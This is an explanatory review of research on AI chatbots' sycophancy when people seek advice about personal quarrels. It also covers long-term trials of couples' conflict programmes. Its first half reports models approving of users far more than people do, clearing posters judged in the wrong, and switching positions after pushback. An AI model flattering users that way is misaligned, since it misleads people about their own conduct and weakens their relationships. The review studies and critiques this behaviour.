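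The best-known evidence is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* study that prompted Anat Perry's commentary on social friction. After discussing a quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot, people felt surer that they had been right and were less willing to mend it. But the comparison chatbot had instructions to blame them, and the results change when researchers compare sycophantic AI with something else.

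### How often models approve of what people did

Cheng and colleagues first gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. Among replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the advice seeker had done or planned to do, people approved in 39% and the models in 87% on average, a difference of 48 percentage points. In the paper's summary, they write that AI affirms users "49% more often" than humans, which is easy to misread because an increase from 39% to 87% is more than a doubling.

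These figures leave out most replies, which neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. An earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), with the same title, gives the counts needed to include them. With those replies included, the models explicitly approved in about 25% of their replies and people in about 12%, so the models were still about twice as likely to approve.

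The next test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models disagreed 51% of the time. One person had found no bins in a park and left their rubbish hanging from a tree, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". The models had to answer either guilty or not guilty, so a coin toss would also have cleared about half of the posters. The 51% alone therefore doesn't show whether a model flatters people or is bad at judging disputes.

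*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how the same model judges a post as an outsider with how it replies to the person who wrote it. The facts of the dispute are the same in both cases, so they can't explain a change in verdict. All seven models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, switched from "in the wrong" to "not in the wrong" significantly more often than they switched the other way.

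Anthropic looked for sycophancy in real conversations with Claude. An automatic grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people wanted guidance about their lives, but in 25% of those about relationships (roughly 1,100 of 4,500). In the sycophantic ones, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was wrong, although it had heard only one side.

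This 25% is not comparable with the 87% above, because Anthropic's grader was meant to count only undue agreement. An assistant that tells Ruth she was right to apologise to Callum has approved of her action, but it is not being sycophantic. The grader was also a Claude model, and it could not check what Callum would have said.

People pushed back on Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, the highest rate for any topic, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all topics, sycophancy appeared in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. So if Claude suggests that Ruth should have mentioned the bill sooner, and she replies with six more things Callum has done, there is a fair chance that Claude will switch to her view. People who push back may also bring harder cases, so pushback may not explain the whole difference.

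### Imagining that you upset someone

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to find out how sycophantic replies affect people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined they had written one of four posts from the Reddit forum. In one post, the writer's wife is six weeks pregnant. The writer tells their parents at a family Christmas, three weeks after their brother's wife had a miscarriage. The brother's wife finds out and cries for the rest of the day.

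Participants then read a reply that either said they had done nothing wrong or explained why they were in the wrong. They rated how far they had been in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated three statements: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again. The average of these three ratings is the measure of willingness to repair.

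In one experiment, the replies sounded like either a machine or a close friend. In the other, some participants believed that a person had written the reply. Neither difference detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Participants trusted the supposed human more than the AI, but the AI's approval affected them just as much.

Participants also wrote a message to the person they had upset. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. This was the study's closest measure of repair. But the recipient was fictional, and Cheng and colleagues had asked for a message "explaining why you are in the right or in the wrong", so many participants may just have repeated the verdict they had read.

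### Talking about a real quarrel

The third experiment is closer to Ruth's situation. Eight hundred people recalled a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. To take part, they had to have experienced something very similar to one of four situations, such as not inviting a sibling to a small party and learning the sibling was hurt. Cheng and colleagues chose situations where both sides could have a case and the stakes were fairly low.

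The table shows how ratings from people who had received approval differed from those of people who had received criticism, in points on the seven-point scale and as a percentage.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
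| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

People seem harder to sway about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. They know things about the other person that they haven't told a chatbot, and they may have made up their minds long ago. The margins of error that Cheng and colleagues report for the live chats imply an effect size (d) of about 0.6 for feeling in the right and about 0.26 for willingness to repair. The chatbot changed people's view of what they had done more than their view of what they should do about it. Plenty of people apologise to end a quarrel without believing they were wrong.

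These findings concern only intentions, and someone who intends to apologise after the chat may later decide not to. Nobody checked whether participants apologised, whether the other person accepted, or whether the two were on better terms a month later. The conflicts were in the past, so some may have been over before the study began, leaving nothing to repair.

A high score also isn't always the better outcome. Someone whose friend was unreasonable would be right to disagree that they should change something about themselves. Cheng and colleagues deliberately used real conflicts that were ambiguous, so we can't say how many participants owed anyone an apology. If the critical chatbot talked some people into apologies they didn't owe, this would count as a benefit on the scale.

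The experiments did not measure whether participants became worse at handling later conflicts. Participants answered questions a few minutes after a single chat, and none were put in a new conflict. Repeated agreement from an assistant could plausibly have this effect. If it tells Ruth after every quarrel that she was in the right, she has no reason to handle the next one differently. Testing this would take months and require seeing how people handle a conflict without the assistant.

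### Compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues decided in advance which side each chatbot in the live experiment would take. Their published instructions told one to see the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to see them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both were to be polite and empathetic, and to suggest actions only if the user asked.

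The experiment therefore shows that the two chatbots had different effects, but not whether approval, criticism or both changed people's willingness to mend things. The reported percentages imply that this willingness averaged about 4.4 after approval and 4.9 after criticism. If people who had talked to no chatbot would have averaged 4.9, then approval made people less willing and criticism had no effect. If they would have averaged 4.4, then approval had no effect and criticism made people more willing. An average in between would mean that both had an effect.

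Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make the same objection in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group. They left one out because, when they tried out neutral replies, people often took them as approval. If Ruth says she snapped at Callum and the assistant goes straight to how to split the bill, she may well conclude that it saw nothing wrong with snapping at him.

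Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, whose three-week trial found lower satisfaction with real social life, built a neutral chatbot. GPT-4o wrote a reply without instructions about whose side to take, and a second step removed any remaining validating language. In an additional study of 1,099 people, they found no more blame and no less perspective-taking after use of a sycophantic AI than after use of the neutral one.

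This finding and Cheng and colleagues' can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. An AI that argues against Ruth may get her to consider Callum's side, while one that agrees with her or stays out of it may leave her about where she was. The replies in Cheng and colleagues' live chats fit this reading. Fewer than 10% of the sycophantic chatbot's replies mentioned the other person's perspective, and the critical chatbot's replies did so much more often. Hearing about the other person's perspective may be what helps, and an assistant can bring it up without blaming anyone.

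Another possibility is that the neutral chatbot also affected users. If people take an absence of criticism as approval, both of Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' chatbots may have made them slightly more sure of themselves, and comparing the two would not reveal it. However, participants could tell the two chatbots apart. The studies also addressed different questions, since someone can take her flatmate's perspective and still not feel like apologising.

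The useful comparison depends on who is deciding. A developer choosing how much an assistant should challenge users about their conflicts can learn something from Cheng and colleagues' result, although nobody would want to release an assistant that tells every user they are at fault. Ruth, deciding late at night whether to consult an assistant, needs to know what would happen if she went to bed instead. Researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use AI to answer her question.

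Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that used no AI, though they did not study quarrels. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to their decision. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. People who talked to it ended up closer together than those who talked to no AI, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers in an accompanying survey expected it to push people further the way they were already leaning. People who talked to the more sycophantic chatbot did not end up detectably further apart than those who talked to no AI.

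Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's facts and counterarguments outweighed its flattery. That could happen in a quarrel too, if an assistant told Ruth that her anger is understandable and then mentioned that Callum may never have seen the bill. I would expect a smaller benefit, though, because an assistant knows a good deal about investing that a participant doesn't, while everything it knows about Callum comes from Ruth. Cheng and colleagues also instructed their sycophantic chatbot to hold that the user was not in the wrong, which left less room for a gentle counterargument.

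### Three weeks of agreement

The additional study supplemented five experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, with 3,075 participants in all. The experiments mostly examined how people see their friends and relatives after talking to an AI. Those views matter for repair because mending a quarrel takes effort, and people may put it off if they expect the other person not to understand them.

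In the short experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI gave people the kind of comfort and reassurance they usually look for from those close to them. In one, 592 people named someone they would normally go to for advice, discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, and then thought about discussing it with that person. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood. Nobody observed an actual conversation with that person, so we don't know whether it would have been as hard as they expected.

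The three-week trial had 1,364 participants, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations each. The researchers chose topics on which agreeing with the user could do harm, with prompts about doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic chatbot gave advice that was more self-centred and less considerate of others than the advice from the neutral and challenging chatbots.

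After three weeks, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as likely to turn to the chatbot for personal advice as to close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with other people. We might expect people to start avoiding each other if their quarrels were going badly wrong. However, time spent together could miss some quarrels. Ruth and Callum share a kitchen, so she would see just as much of him during a quarrel as before it.

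Going to an AI instead of a friend could itself affect how people handle conflict. A friend who has met Callum can tell Ruth that he is always like this in autumn, or that she was just as sharp with her last flatmate. The assistant has only the information she chooses to give it. The trial did not measure whether people apologised more or less, or how they behaved when someone next got angry with them.

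### Why people choose the assistant that agrees

In the last of the five experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The 54.6% who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

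Participants made these choices after only three turns with each chatbot. Ruth might prefer a chatbot that agrees with her on the night of the quarrel and a sterner one a week later, when Callum still isn't speaking to her.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference. In the live chats, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its replies about half a point higher for quality on a seven-point scale than people who used the critical one. They also trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The sycophantic chatbot therefore got better session ratings even though its users were less willing to repair the conflict. Participants did not seem to realise that it was sycophantic, since 7% spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% who said so of the critical chatbot.

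However, when Conlon and Schwardmann made their ordinary chatbot more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less keen to use it again. People may like some agreement but find too much tiresome. These participants were comparing a lot of flattery with a moderate amount, while those in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' study could compare flattery with almost none or with open criticism. Investment decisions are also less personal than a falling-out, after which people probably want more comfort.

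In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning would let people enjoy a chatbot's agreement without believing it. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own with the sycophantic chatbot from Cheng and colleagues' live experiment. Some saw no label above the chat. Others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had also been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

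The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less (d of 0.16 to 0.18 for moral trust) and feel less inclined to come back to it. But these people felt about as sure that they had been right, and were about as willing to repair the conflict, as people who had seen no label. The stronger warnings may still have helped slightly, since the margins of error allow for a reduction of up to about 0.2 in how right people felt. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's influence may come from making people feel understood, which none of the labels changed. I find this plausible, because Ruth can know that a friend always takes her side and still leave the conversation feeling that Callum has treated her badly.

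### Have newer models improved?

Cheng and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and ran the live chats on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anthropic has since tried to reduce sycophancy by building training scenarios from the ways people pushed back against Claude about relationships, such as criticising its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. Claude Opus 4.7 then showed half the sycophancy of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in relationship guidance, and also improved in other areas of life.

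Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic, having it continue from the middle as if the earlier replies had been its own. This made the test harder, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. In one conversation, a person asked whether their texts were clingy, and an older model changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Much else had changed between the two versions, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training scenarios caused the improvement.

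Results from other developers' models are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann sent opening messages from their experiment to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. But they scored only the first reply to each message, and sycophancy often starts later. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so testing an assistant with a single question would miss most of them.

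*FIGS* also tested whether the models supported users who deserved it, and with ordinary instructions they nearly always did. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it made seven of them significantly more likely to be cold, sometimes severely so, towards users who deserved support. Coldness can also be a problem in a quarrel, because an assistant can't help users mend a relationship if they stop reading its replies.

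Features that make assistants more convenient may work against these improvements. In *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found that models agreed with people more when given a stored profile of the user, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dana Calacci, a co-author, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model, and that Cheng and colleagues' figures may be "a bit of a floor". An assistant that Ruth has told about Callum every week since September may be more likely to side with her than one she is using for the first time.

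Even an up-to-date test may not show how the assistant on Ruth's phone behaves. Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection meant for software developers, while most people use an app or a website. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two. One of its measures gives a model each side of a dispute in turn, told in the first person, and counts how often the model clears both people. An assistant fails if it tells Ruth that she did nothing wrong and then tells Callum the same.

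## Do the effects of advice last for weeks or years?

Most of the experiments with AI assistants lasted a day or less. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' trial of sycophantic chatbots, one of the longer ones, lasted three weeks. Psychologists have followed couples for years after other kinds of help, including writing exercises, classes and films. Their trials give some idea of how long an effect can last. They also raise the question of whether arguing better improves a relationship, which is awkward for anyone who wants assistants to teach people to argue well.

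### Seven minutes of writing every four months

In *A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time*, Finkel, Slotter and colleagues (2013) followed 120 married couples in the Chicago area for two years. Every four months, both spouses rated their satisfaction, love, intimacy, trust, passion and commitment, and the researchers averaged the six ratings into one score for marital quality. From the fourth month on, they also described their most significant disagreement since the last survey and rated how upset they were about it.

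In the second year, a randomly chosen half of the couples spent an extra seven minutes writing at the end of three of these surveys. They described how a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone would see the disagreement, what stopped them from taking that view during arguments, and how they could do so over the next four months. Ruth might write that an outsider would see two flatmates who had never agreed on a rule about guests, and that she forgets this when she gets home tired. The couples doing the exercise also got email reminders, while the others got a friendly note.

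Marital quality fell steadily in both groups during the first year. It went on falling in the second year among couples who didn't do the exercise, but levelled off among those who did. Leaving out a term for an immediate jump, which was close to zero, the fitted model is

change in quality = −0.06 × (four-month periods since the study began) + 0.05 × (four-month periods since the first exercise)

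After two years, couples who didn't do the exercise had lost 6 × 0.06 = 0.36. Couples who did it had lost 0.36 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.21, most of it before they started the exercise. The gap of 0.15 is small, because 1 on this scale is roughly the spread between people, but it is a good result for 21 minutes of writing, and it was still widening when the study ended.

However, the study doesn't show that the effects of one session of reflection last for two years. Couples repeated the exercise every four months, and the final survey came only four months after the last session and two months after the last reminder. If Ruth consulted an assistant once in September, she would get much less help than these couples did.

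Finkel and colleagues also did not measure how couples argued after the exercise. The couples discussed a conflict in the laboratory at the start, but everything after that took place online and relied on their own ratings. Repeatedly asking people to be fair-minded about their spouse may also lead them to rate the marriage more kindly. The couples who did the exercise became less distressed about their conflicts over time, and this seemed to explain part of the benefit, although the link between distress and marital quality was borderline (p = 0.057). Finkel and colleagues think these couples probably retaliated less too, but say that confirming this would require analysing their behaviour.

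### Conflict training against five films

Ronald Rogge, a psychologist at the University of Rochester, led a trial that compared training in conflict skills with two other kinds of help. The trial followed 174 engaged and newly married couples for three years. The university's *Divorce rate cut in half for couples who discussed relationship movies* describes what each group did.

One group took a course called PREP, which taught couples to slow down a heated discussion by having one partner listen and then paraphrase what the other had said. Another took a course called CARE, on compassion, acceptance and teamwork. Each course took about 20 hours over a month, nearly all of it with a therapist. The remaining treated couples spent about half as long watching five films about relationships. After each film they discussed a list of questions, such as whether the couple on screen opened up to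 each other or just snapped, and how their own relationship compared.

Within three years, 24% of couples who had received no help had separated or divorced, compared with 11% of couples in the three programmes, according to the study's abstract (reprinted in the Marriage Resource Centre's *Marriage at the Movies*). The programmes did not differ detectably from one another. Rogge concluded that many couples may already know what they are doing right and wrong, and only need to think about how they behave.

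This would be encouraging for anyone designing an assistant, since asking Ruth a few questions about her own conduct is much easier than teaching her a technique. But the trial was small. If the four groups were about the same size, each had about 44 couples, and about ten of the untreated couples split up, compared with five at an 11% rate. The comparison between conflict training and films is even less precise. With groups that size, the difference in break-up rates has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so one programme could have been much better than the other.

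The untreated couples may also not have been chosen at random. According to the abstract, the researchers randomly assigned couples to the two courses, then compared them with the film group and the untreated group. Kyle Piecora's summary, *Marriage & Training*, describes the untreated couples as "not able to attend treatment". The University of Rochester notes that they resembled the others in age, education and satisfaction, but couples who don't have time to attend may be under more strain than couples who do. The programmes may therefore not account for all of the difference between 24% and 11%.

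It is also debatable whether the film group went without training. The Marriage Resource Centre, which runs marriage courses itself, notes that the discussion questions told couples which behaviours were good and which were bad. The couples then spent about 45 minutes a week talking about how people argue, which gave them at least some practice in discussing a touchy subject.

Judging by how couples described themselves, each course seemed to do worse than the other on what it taught. Hostile conflict declined more slowly among wives who had learned conflict skills than among wives who had learned acceptance. Positive behaviour declined faster among couples who had learned acceptance than among those who had learned conflict skills. Rogge and colleagues suggest that training may make couples notice their failings more, as may have happened to Rehearsal's users.

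### How long the skills last

The most hopeful long-term result for skills comes from an earlier trial of PREP. *Preventing marital distress through communication and conflict management training* (1993) found that five years after the course, couples who had taken it communicated more positively and less negatively than the comparison couples, and had less violence. However, some couples declined the course when it was offered, and those who accepted may already have been more prepared to work on their marriage.

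Other results are less hopeful. In *Interventions for Couples*, Bradbury and Bodenmann (2020) review research on programmes that aim to prevent relationship trouble. Across 37 studies, couples communicated better than comparison couples just after a programme, by an average d of 0.44. In *Effects of Relationship Education on Couple Communication and Satisfaction*, Williamson, Altman and colleagues (2015) report that in studies with a later follow-up, this advantage had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. They also describe a trial in which 217 couples had either 12 hours of skills training or the usual preparation for marriage. A year later, trained husbands behaved more positively than untrained ones, but trained wives did not, and neither group behaved less negatively than their untrained counterparts.

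The benefits of even intensive help fade for many people. Bradbury and Bodenmann report a trial of two forms of couple therapy in which 66% of distressed couples had recovered or improved by the end of treatment, compared with about 48% five years later. In a trial of a 12-hour course, couples who had started out unhappy were better off than comparison couples after six months (d = 0.47), but the gain had reversed after four years. A six-month trial of an AI assistant could miss a reversal like that.

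### Does arguing better make couples happier?

Williamson and colleagues tested this with data from Supporting Healthy Marriage, a US government project for low-income parents. Couples in the programme were offered 24 to 30 hours of classes on communication, conflict and other parts of married life, along with social events and help from a support worker. The comparison couples received none of this but could use other services. Across all 6,298 couples, the programme had the same very small positive effect on satisfaction after one year and after two and a half years (d = 0.13).

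The analysis covered 1,034 couples whom interviewers filmed at home after one year and who also answered questions at two and a half years. Each couple had three seven-minute discussions, one of them about a disagreement, and trained coders rated how effective, hostile and warm both partners were. The discussions came close to testing later skill without help, because the partners managed them by themselves, months after most of the classes had ended.

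Among couples with more disadvantages, such as unemployment or very low income, those in the programme communicated more effectively and with less hostility than the comparison couples. The differences had a Cohen's d of somewhat under 0.3. The programme did not detectably improve communication among better-off couples, though it made them slightly more satisfied too.

If the classes made couples happier by teaching them to communicate, two things should be true. The classes should improve communication, and better communication should lead to greater satisfaction later. The size of the effect through communication is then

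effect through communication = (effect of programme on communication) × (effect of communication on later satisfaction)

For the disadvantaged couples, effective communication gives 0.14 × (−0.19) = −0.03, and hostility gives (−0.13) × (−0.15) = 0.02. These nearly cancel out, but the programme's total effect on satisfaction was 0.14 in the same units. The programme must have made couples happier in some other way. Perhaps they benefited from a regular evening together, or from the support worker's help with practical problems.

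Couples who communicated well after a year tended to be slightly happier later, but they had mostly been happier to begin with. Once Williamson and colleagues adjusted for that, none of the three measures of communication clearly predicted a change in satisfaction.

Hostility may still be harmful. Less hostile couples became somewhat more satisfied in both the disadvantaged and the better-off groups (the estimate was −0.15 in each). Neither result was significant alone (p = 0.11 and 0.06), but combining them would give a p-value of about 0.01. Hostility is only one of three measures, and couples were not randomly assigned to be less hostile. Still, the result fits the idea that avoiding contempt matters more than phrasing things well.

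*How Do Couple Relationship Interventions Improve Individual Well‐Being?* (2025) found that how much people felt their partner supported them predicted how their satisfaction changed over the six months after a programme, but the amount of conflict in the couple's communication did not. Bradbury and Bodenmann also cite an analysis of many trials, which found that programmes emphasising communication skills worked no better than others. Bradbury also worked on Rogge's trial and on Williamson and colleagues' analysis, so these sources are not fully independent.

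Couples might get better at handling conflict without becoming more satisfied, for several reasons. A seven-minute filmed disagreement is a small sample of a marriage. Couples who are short of money may be unable to pay the rent however well they discuss it. Satisfaction is also only a proxy for skill, since handling a conflict well can mean separating. A trial of an assistant therefore has to measure behaviour and satisfaction separately.

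### A chatbot against the writing exercise

Vowels and colleagues compared Finkel's exercise with a chatbot session. They recruited 258 people who had a partner and a particular problem they wanted to work on. About half talked for 20 to 30 minutes to Amanda, a version of GPT-4o instructed to act as a relationship therapist. Amanda was instructed to ask one question at a time and give no advice for at least ten exchanges. The others spent up to 20 minutes writing a factual account of a recent disagreement and then answering Finkel's three questions. Everyone took part without their partner, in a single session, and filled in questionnaires beforehand, immediately afterwards and two weeks later.

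Both groups improved on 13 of the 14 outcomes, all except confidence in the relationship. These are the average scores on four of them. Higher is better for communication and satisfaction, and lower is better for the other two.

| Outcome | Group | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication about the problem | Chatbot | 4.63 | 5.09 | 5.30 |
| | Writing | 4.62 | 5.09 | 5.33 |
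| Relationship satisfaction | Chatbot | 15.89 | 16.30 | 16.46 |
| | Writing | 16.58 | 16.75 | 16.95 |
| Distress about the problem | Chatbot | 3.92 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| | Writing | 3.50 | 3.37 | 2.82 |
| Withdrawing when the partner makes demands | Chatbot | 3.11 | 2.80 | 2.75 |
| | Writing | 3.16 | 3.24 | 3.05 |

Straight after the session, chatbot users reported less of a pattern in which their partner presses them to talk and they withdraw. This was the chatbot's only advantage, and two weeks later the groups no longer differed significantly. The early difference may have been due to chance, which can easily produce one difference among 14 outcomes. The writing group was less distressed overall, but it had also been less distressed before the session.

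In the chatbot group, ratings of communication about the problem rose by 0.67 over two weeks, and 0.46 of that rise had already happened by the end of the session. The writing group's scores followed the same pattern. Participants were very unlikely to have talked with their partner again by then, so most of the improvement must have been in how they saw their communication or how they felt like answering the questions. A more hopeful view may help someone start a difficult conversation, but the questionnaire can't show whether it did.

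### Would they have improved anyway?

Vowels and colleagues conclude that both the chatbot and the writing exercise were effective, but they had no group that did neither, so they can't know this. People with a relationship problem often feel better after two weeks whatever they do. They tend to sign up for help when the problem is at its worst, so their next rating is likely to be better. If Ruth had joined the study on the Monday after her quarrel with Callum, she would probably have been less upset by the end of the month even without the chatbot or the writing exercise. Participants may also give more positive answers after a session they know was supposed to help.

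Supporting Healthy Marriage shows how much couples can change without a programme. Average satisfaction among the 1,034 couples rose by more than three points on a 35-point scale over two and a half years. The programme can explain only a small part of that rise, so the comparison couples must have improved by more than two points. Without a comparison group, the whole rise would have looked like an effect of the classes.

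Those 1,034 couples were also the ones who had kept answering, which probably made the trend look better. The Amanda trial has a similar weakness, because Vowels and colleagues analysed only people who had completed their session, leaving out 61 of the 319 who started. Some of the 61 did not qualify or did not finish the survey, and others had technical trouble or stopped talking to the chatbot. The results would therefore omit anyone who quit because they found Amanda's questions irritating. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions may make the sessions look more effective than they would be in ordinary use.

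Amanda did as well after two weeks as an exercise that had already protected marriages, but this is little evidence that either method helps. Finkel and colleagues, who tested the exercise, did not measure what one session does in two weeks. Both spouses in their study did the exercise three times, and the couples were first measured again four months later. They themselves asked whether the exercise would still work if only one spouse did it.

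One of the two methods may still be better than the other. With about 120 people in each group at follow-up, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.25 in d, so the study could have missed a small but useful advantage. Most participants were also fairly happy with their relationships, which left less room for improvement.

A trial by Doss and colleagues (2020) shows why an untreated group is useful. They assigned low-income couples to one of two online programmes or to a waiting list. As in the Amanda trial, the two programmes produced nearly the same results, with a typical difference of d = 0.11. But couples in the programmes improved more than couples on the waiting list, by a typical d of 0.46 across measures that included conflict and emotional support. The improvement lasted for the four months after the programmes ended. This is good evidence that the programmes changed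 how couples rated their relationships, although couples on the waiting list knew they were still waiting, which may have affected their ratings. The programmes did not significantly reduce break-ups within six months.

### Following advice from a chat about hobbies

In the much larger trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. But 59.5% of people who had only chatted about hobbies said the same, so the first figure doesn't show by itself that chatbots change what people do about their problems.

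Some of them were probably telling the truth, because the chatbot made suggestions in the hobby chats as well, about four for every ten exchanges. Someone who asked about watercolours may well have bought the paper it recommended. So 59.5% isn't the share of people who would say yes whatever happened, but it does show that a majority can report following advice when they hadn't discussed their personal lives.

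People who say they followed the advice may also have done very different things. If the assistant tells Ruth to be patient, listen to Callum and suggest a three-way split of the bill, she could do any one of these and truthfully say that she followed its advice. She could also say so if she listened to him for a minute and then shouted. Luettgau and colleagues warn that people may misremember what they did or give the answer that makes them look good.

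Comparing people who followed the advice with people who didn't is even more misleading. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, people who said they had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale, and their well-being had improved more. These differences don't show that the advice worked, because people in the hobby group who said they had followed the advice also rated it about a point higher, and their well-being had improved at least as much. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps people who are ready to change something both act on suggestions and start to feel better. Some may give positive answers to every question.

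The random comparison avoids this problem, and it shows no lasting benefit to well-being. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the estimated difference between the groups on a combined well-being score was −0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.07 to 0.04. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share of users who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Advice based on those details also led to slightly better well-being than advice without them, but no better than a chat about hobbies.

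The trial was large enough that its results make it unlikely that the advice produced a substantial lasting gain in well-being compared with the hobby chats. But the well-being score included questions about sleep, physical symptoms and mood at work as well as social life, and many participants had talked about their health or career. A participant could have handled a quarrel much better than usual that fortnight without any change in their score.

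Researchers following up on a conflict could ask for specific details. Before she closes the app, Ruth could write down what she intends to do, such as apologising to Callum for raising the bill in front of his girlfriend. Two weeks later, the researchers could ask her what she said to him and when. With her permission, they could also ask Callum whether she apologised.

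## How can a later change be credited to the assistant?

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant about her quarrels all autumn, and at Christmas lunch she answers her sister calmly for once. The assistant may have taught her to do that, or her sister may have been gentler this year, or Callum may have moved out and Ruth may be sleeping better. Asking Ruth whether she took the advice can't establish that the assistant caused the change, as the hobby chats in Luettgau and colleagues' trial showed. Researchers have to rule out the other explanations, and most of them require a separate precaution.

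### Asking for help at the worst moment

As in the Amanda trial, people may seek help when things are at their worst and recover even without it. In interviews described in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, 18 people who used chatbots for company had often turned to them during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship.

An assistant that has no effect can look helpful or harmful, depending on the comparison researchers use. If Ruth's tension with Callum usually sits around 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and she opens the app only when it reaches 8, it will probably be back near 4 two weeks later, whatever the assistant told her. Researchers who compared her scores before and after would credit the assistant with a four-point improvement. If they instead compared users with non-users on the night of the quarrel, they would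 find Ruth four points worse off than a contented neighbour and might blame the assistant.

Random assignment separates the assistant's effect from natural recovery, because on average people in both groups join at equally bad moments and would recover at the same rate without it. Setting the dates of later tests in advance also helps, because otherwise some people might be tested the day after an argument just because they opened the app then.

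### Heavy users and light users

If an assistant teaches people to handle conflict, those who use it more should learn more. Comparing heavy users with light ones requires no experiment, but it can mislead because the two groups differ in other ways, as do people who ask for advice and those who don't. Heavy users may have worse flatmates, which would make heavy use look harmful, or they may think harder about their quarrels, which would make it look helpful.

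*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) shows that comparisons among people who all used a chatbot can be misleading. The study randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. In the chatbot group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.52). The same pattern appeared for the word games (0.33), possibly because some people give stronger answers to every question. The correlation for the games was weaker and faded after the first week, so the chatbot may still explain part of the correlation in its group.

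### Which came first?

A panel study surveys the same people several times, which shows whether chatbot use rises before or after a problem does. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. It surveyed them four times, four months apart, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). In each survey, 26% to 30% of people said they had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

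Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but more chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

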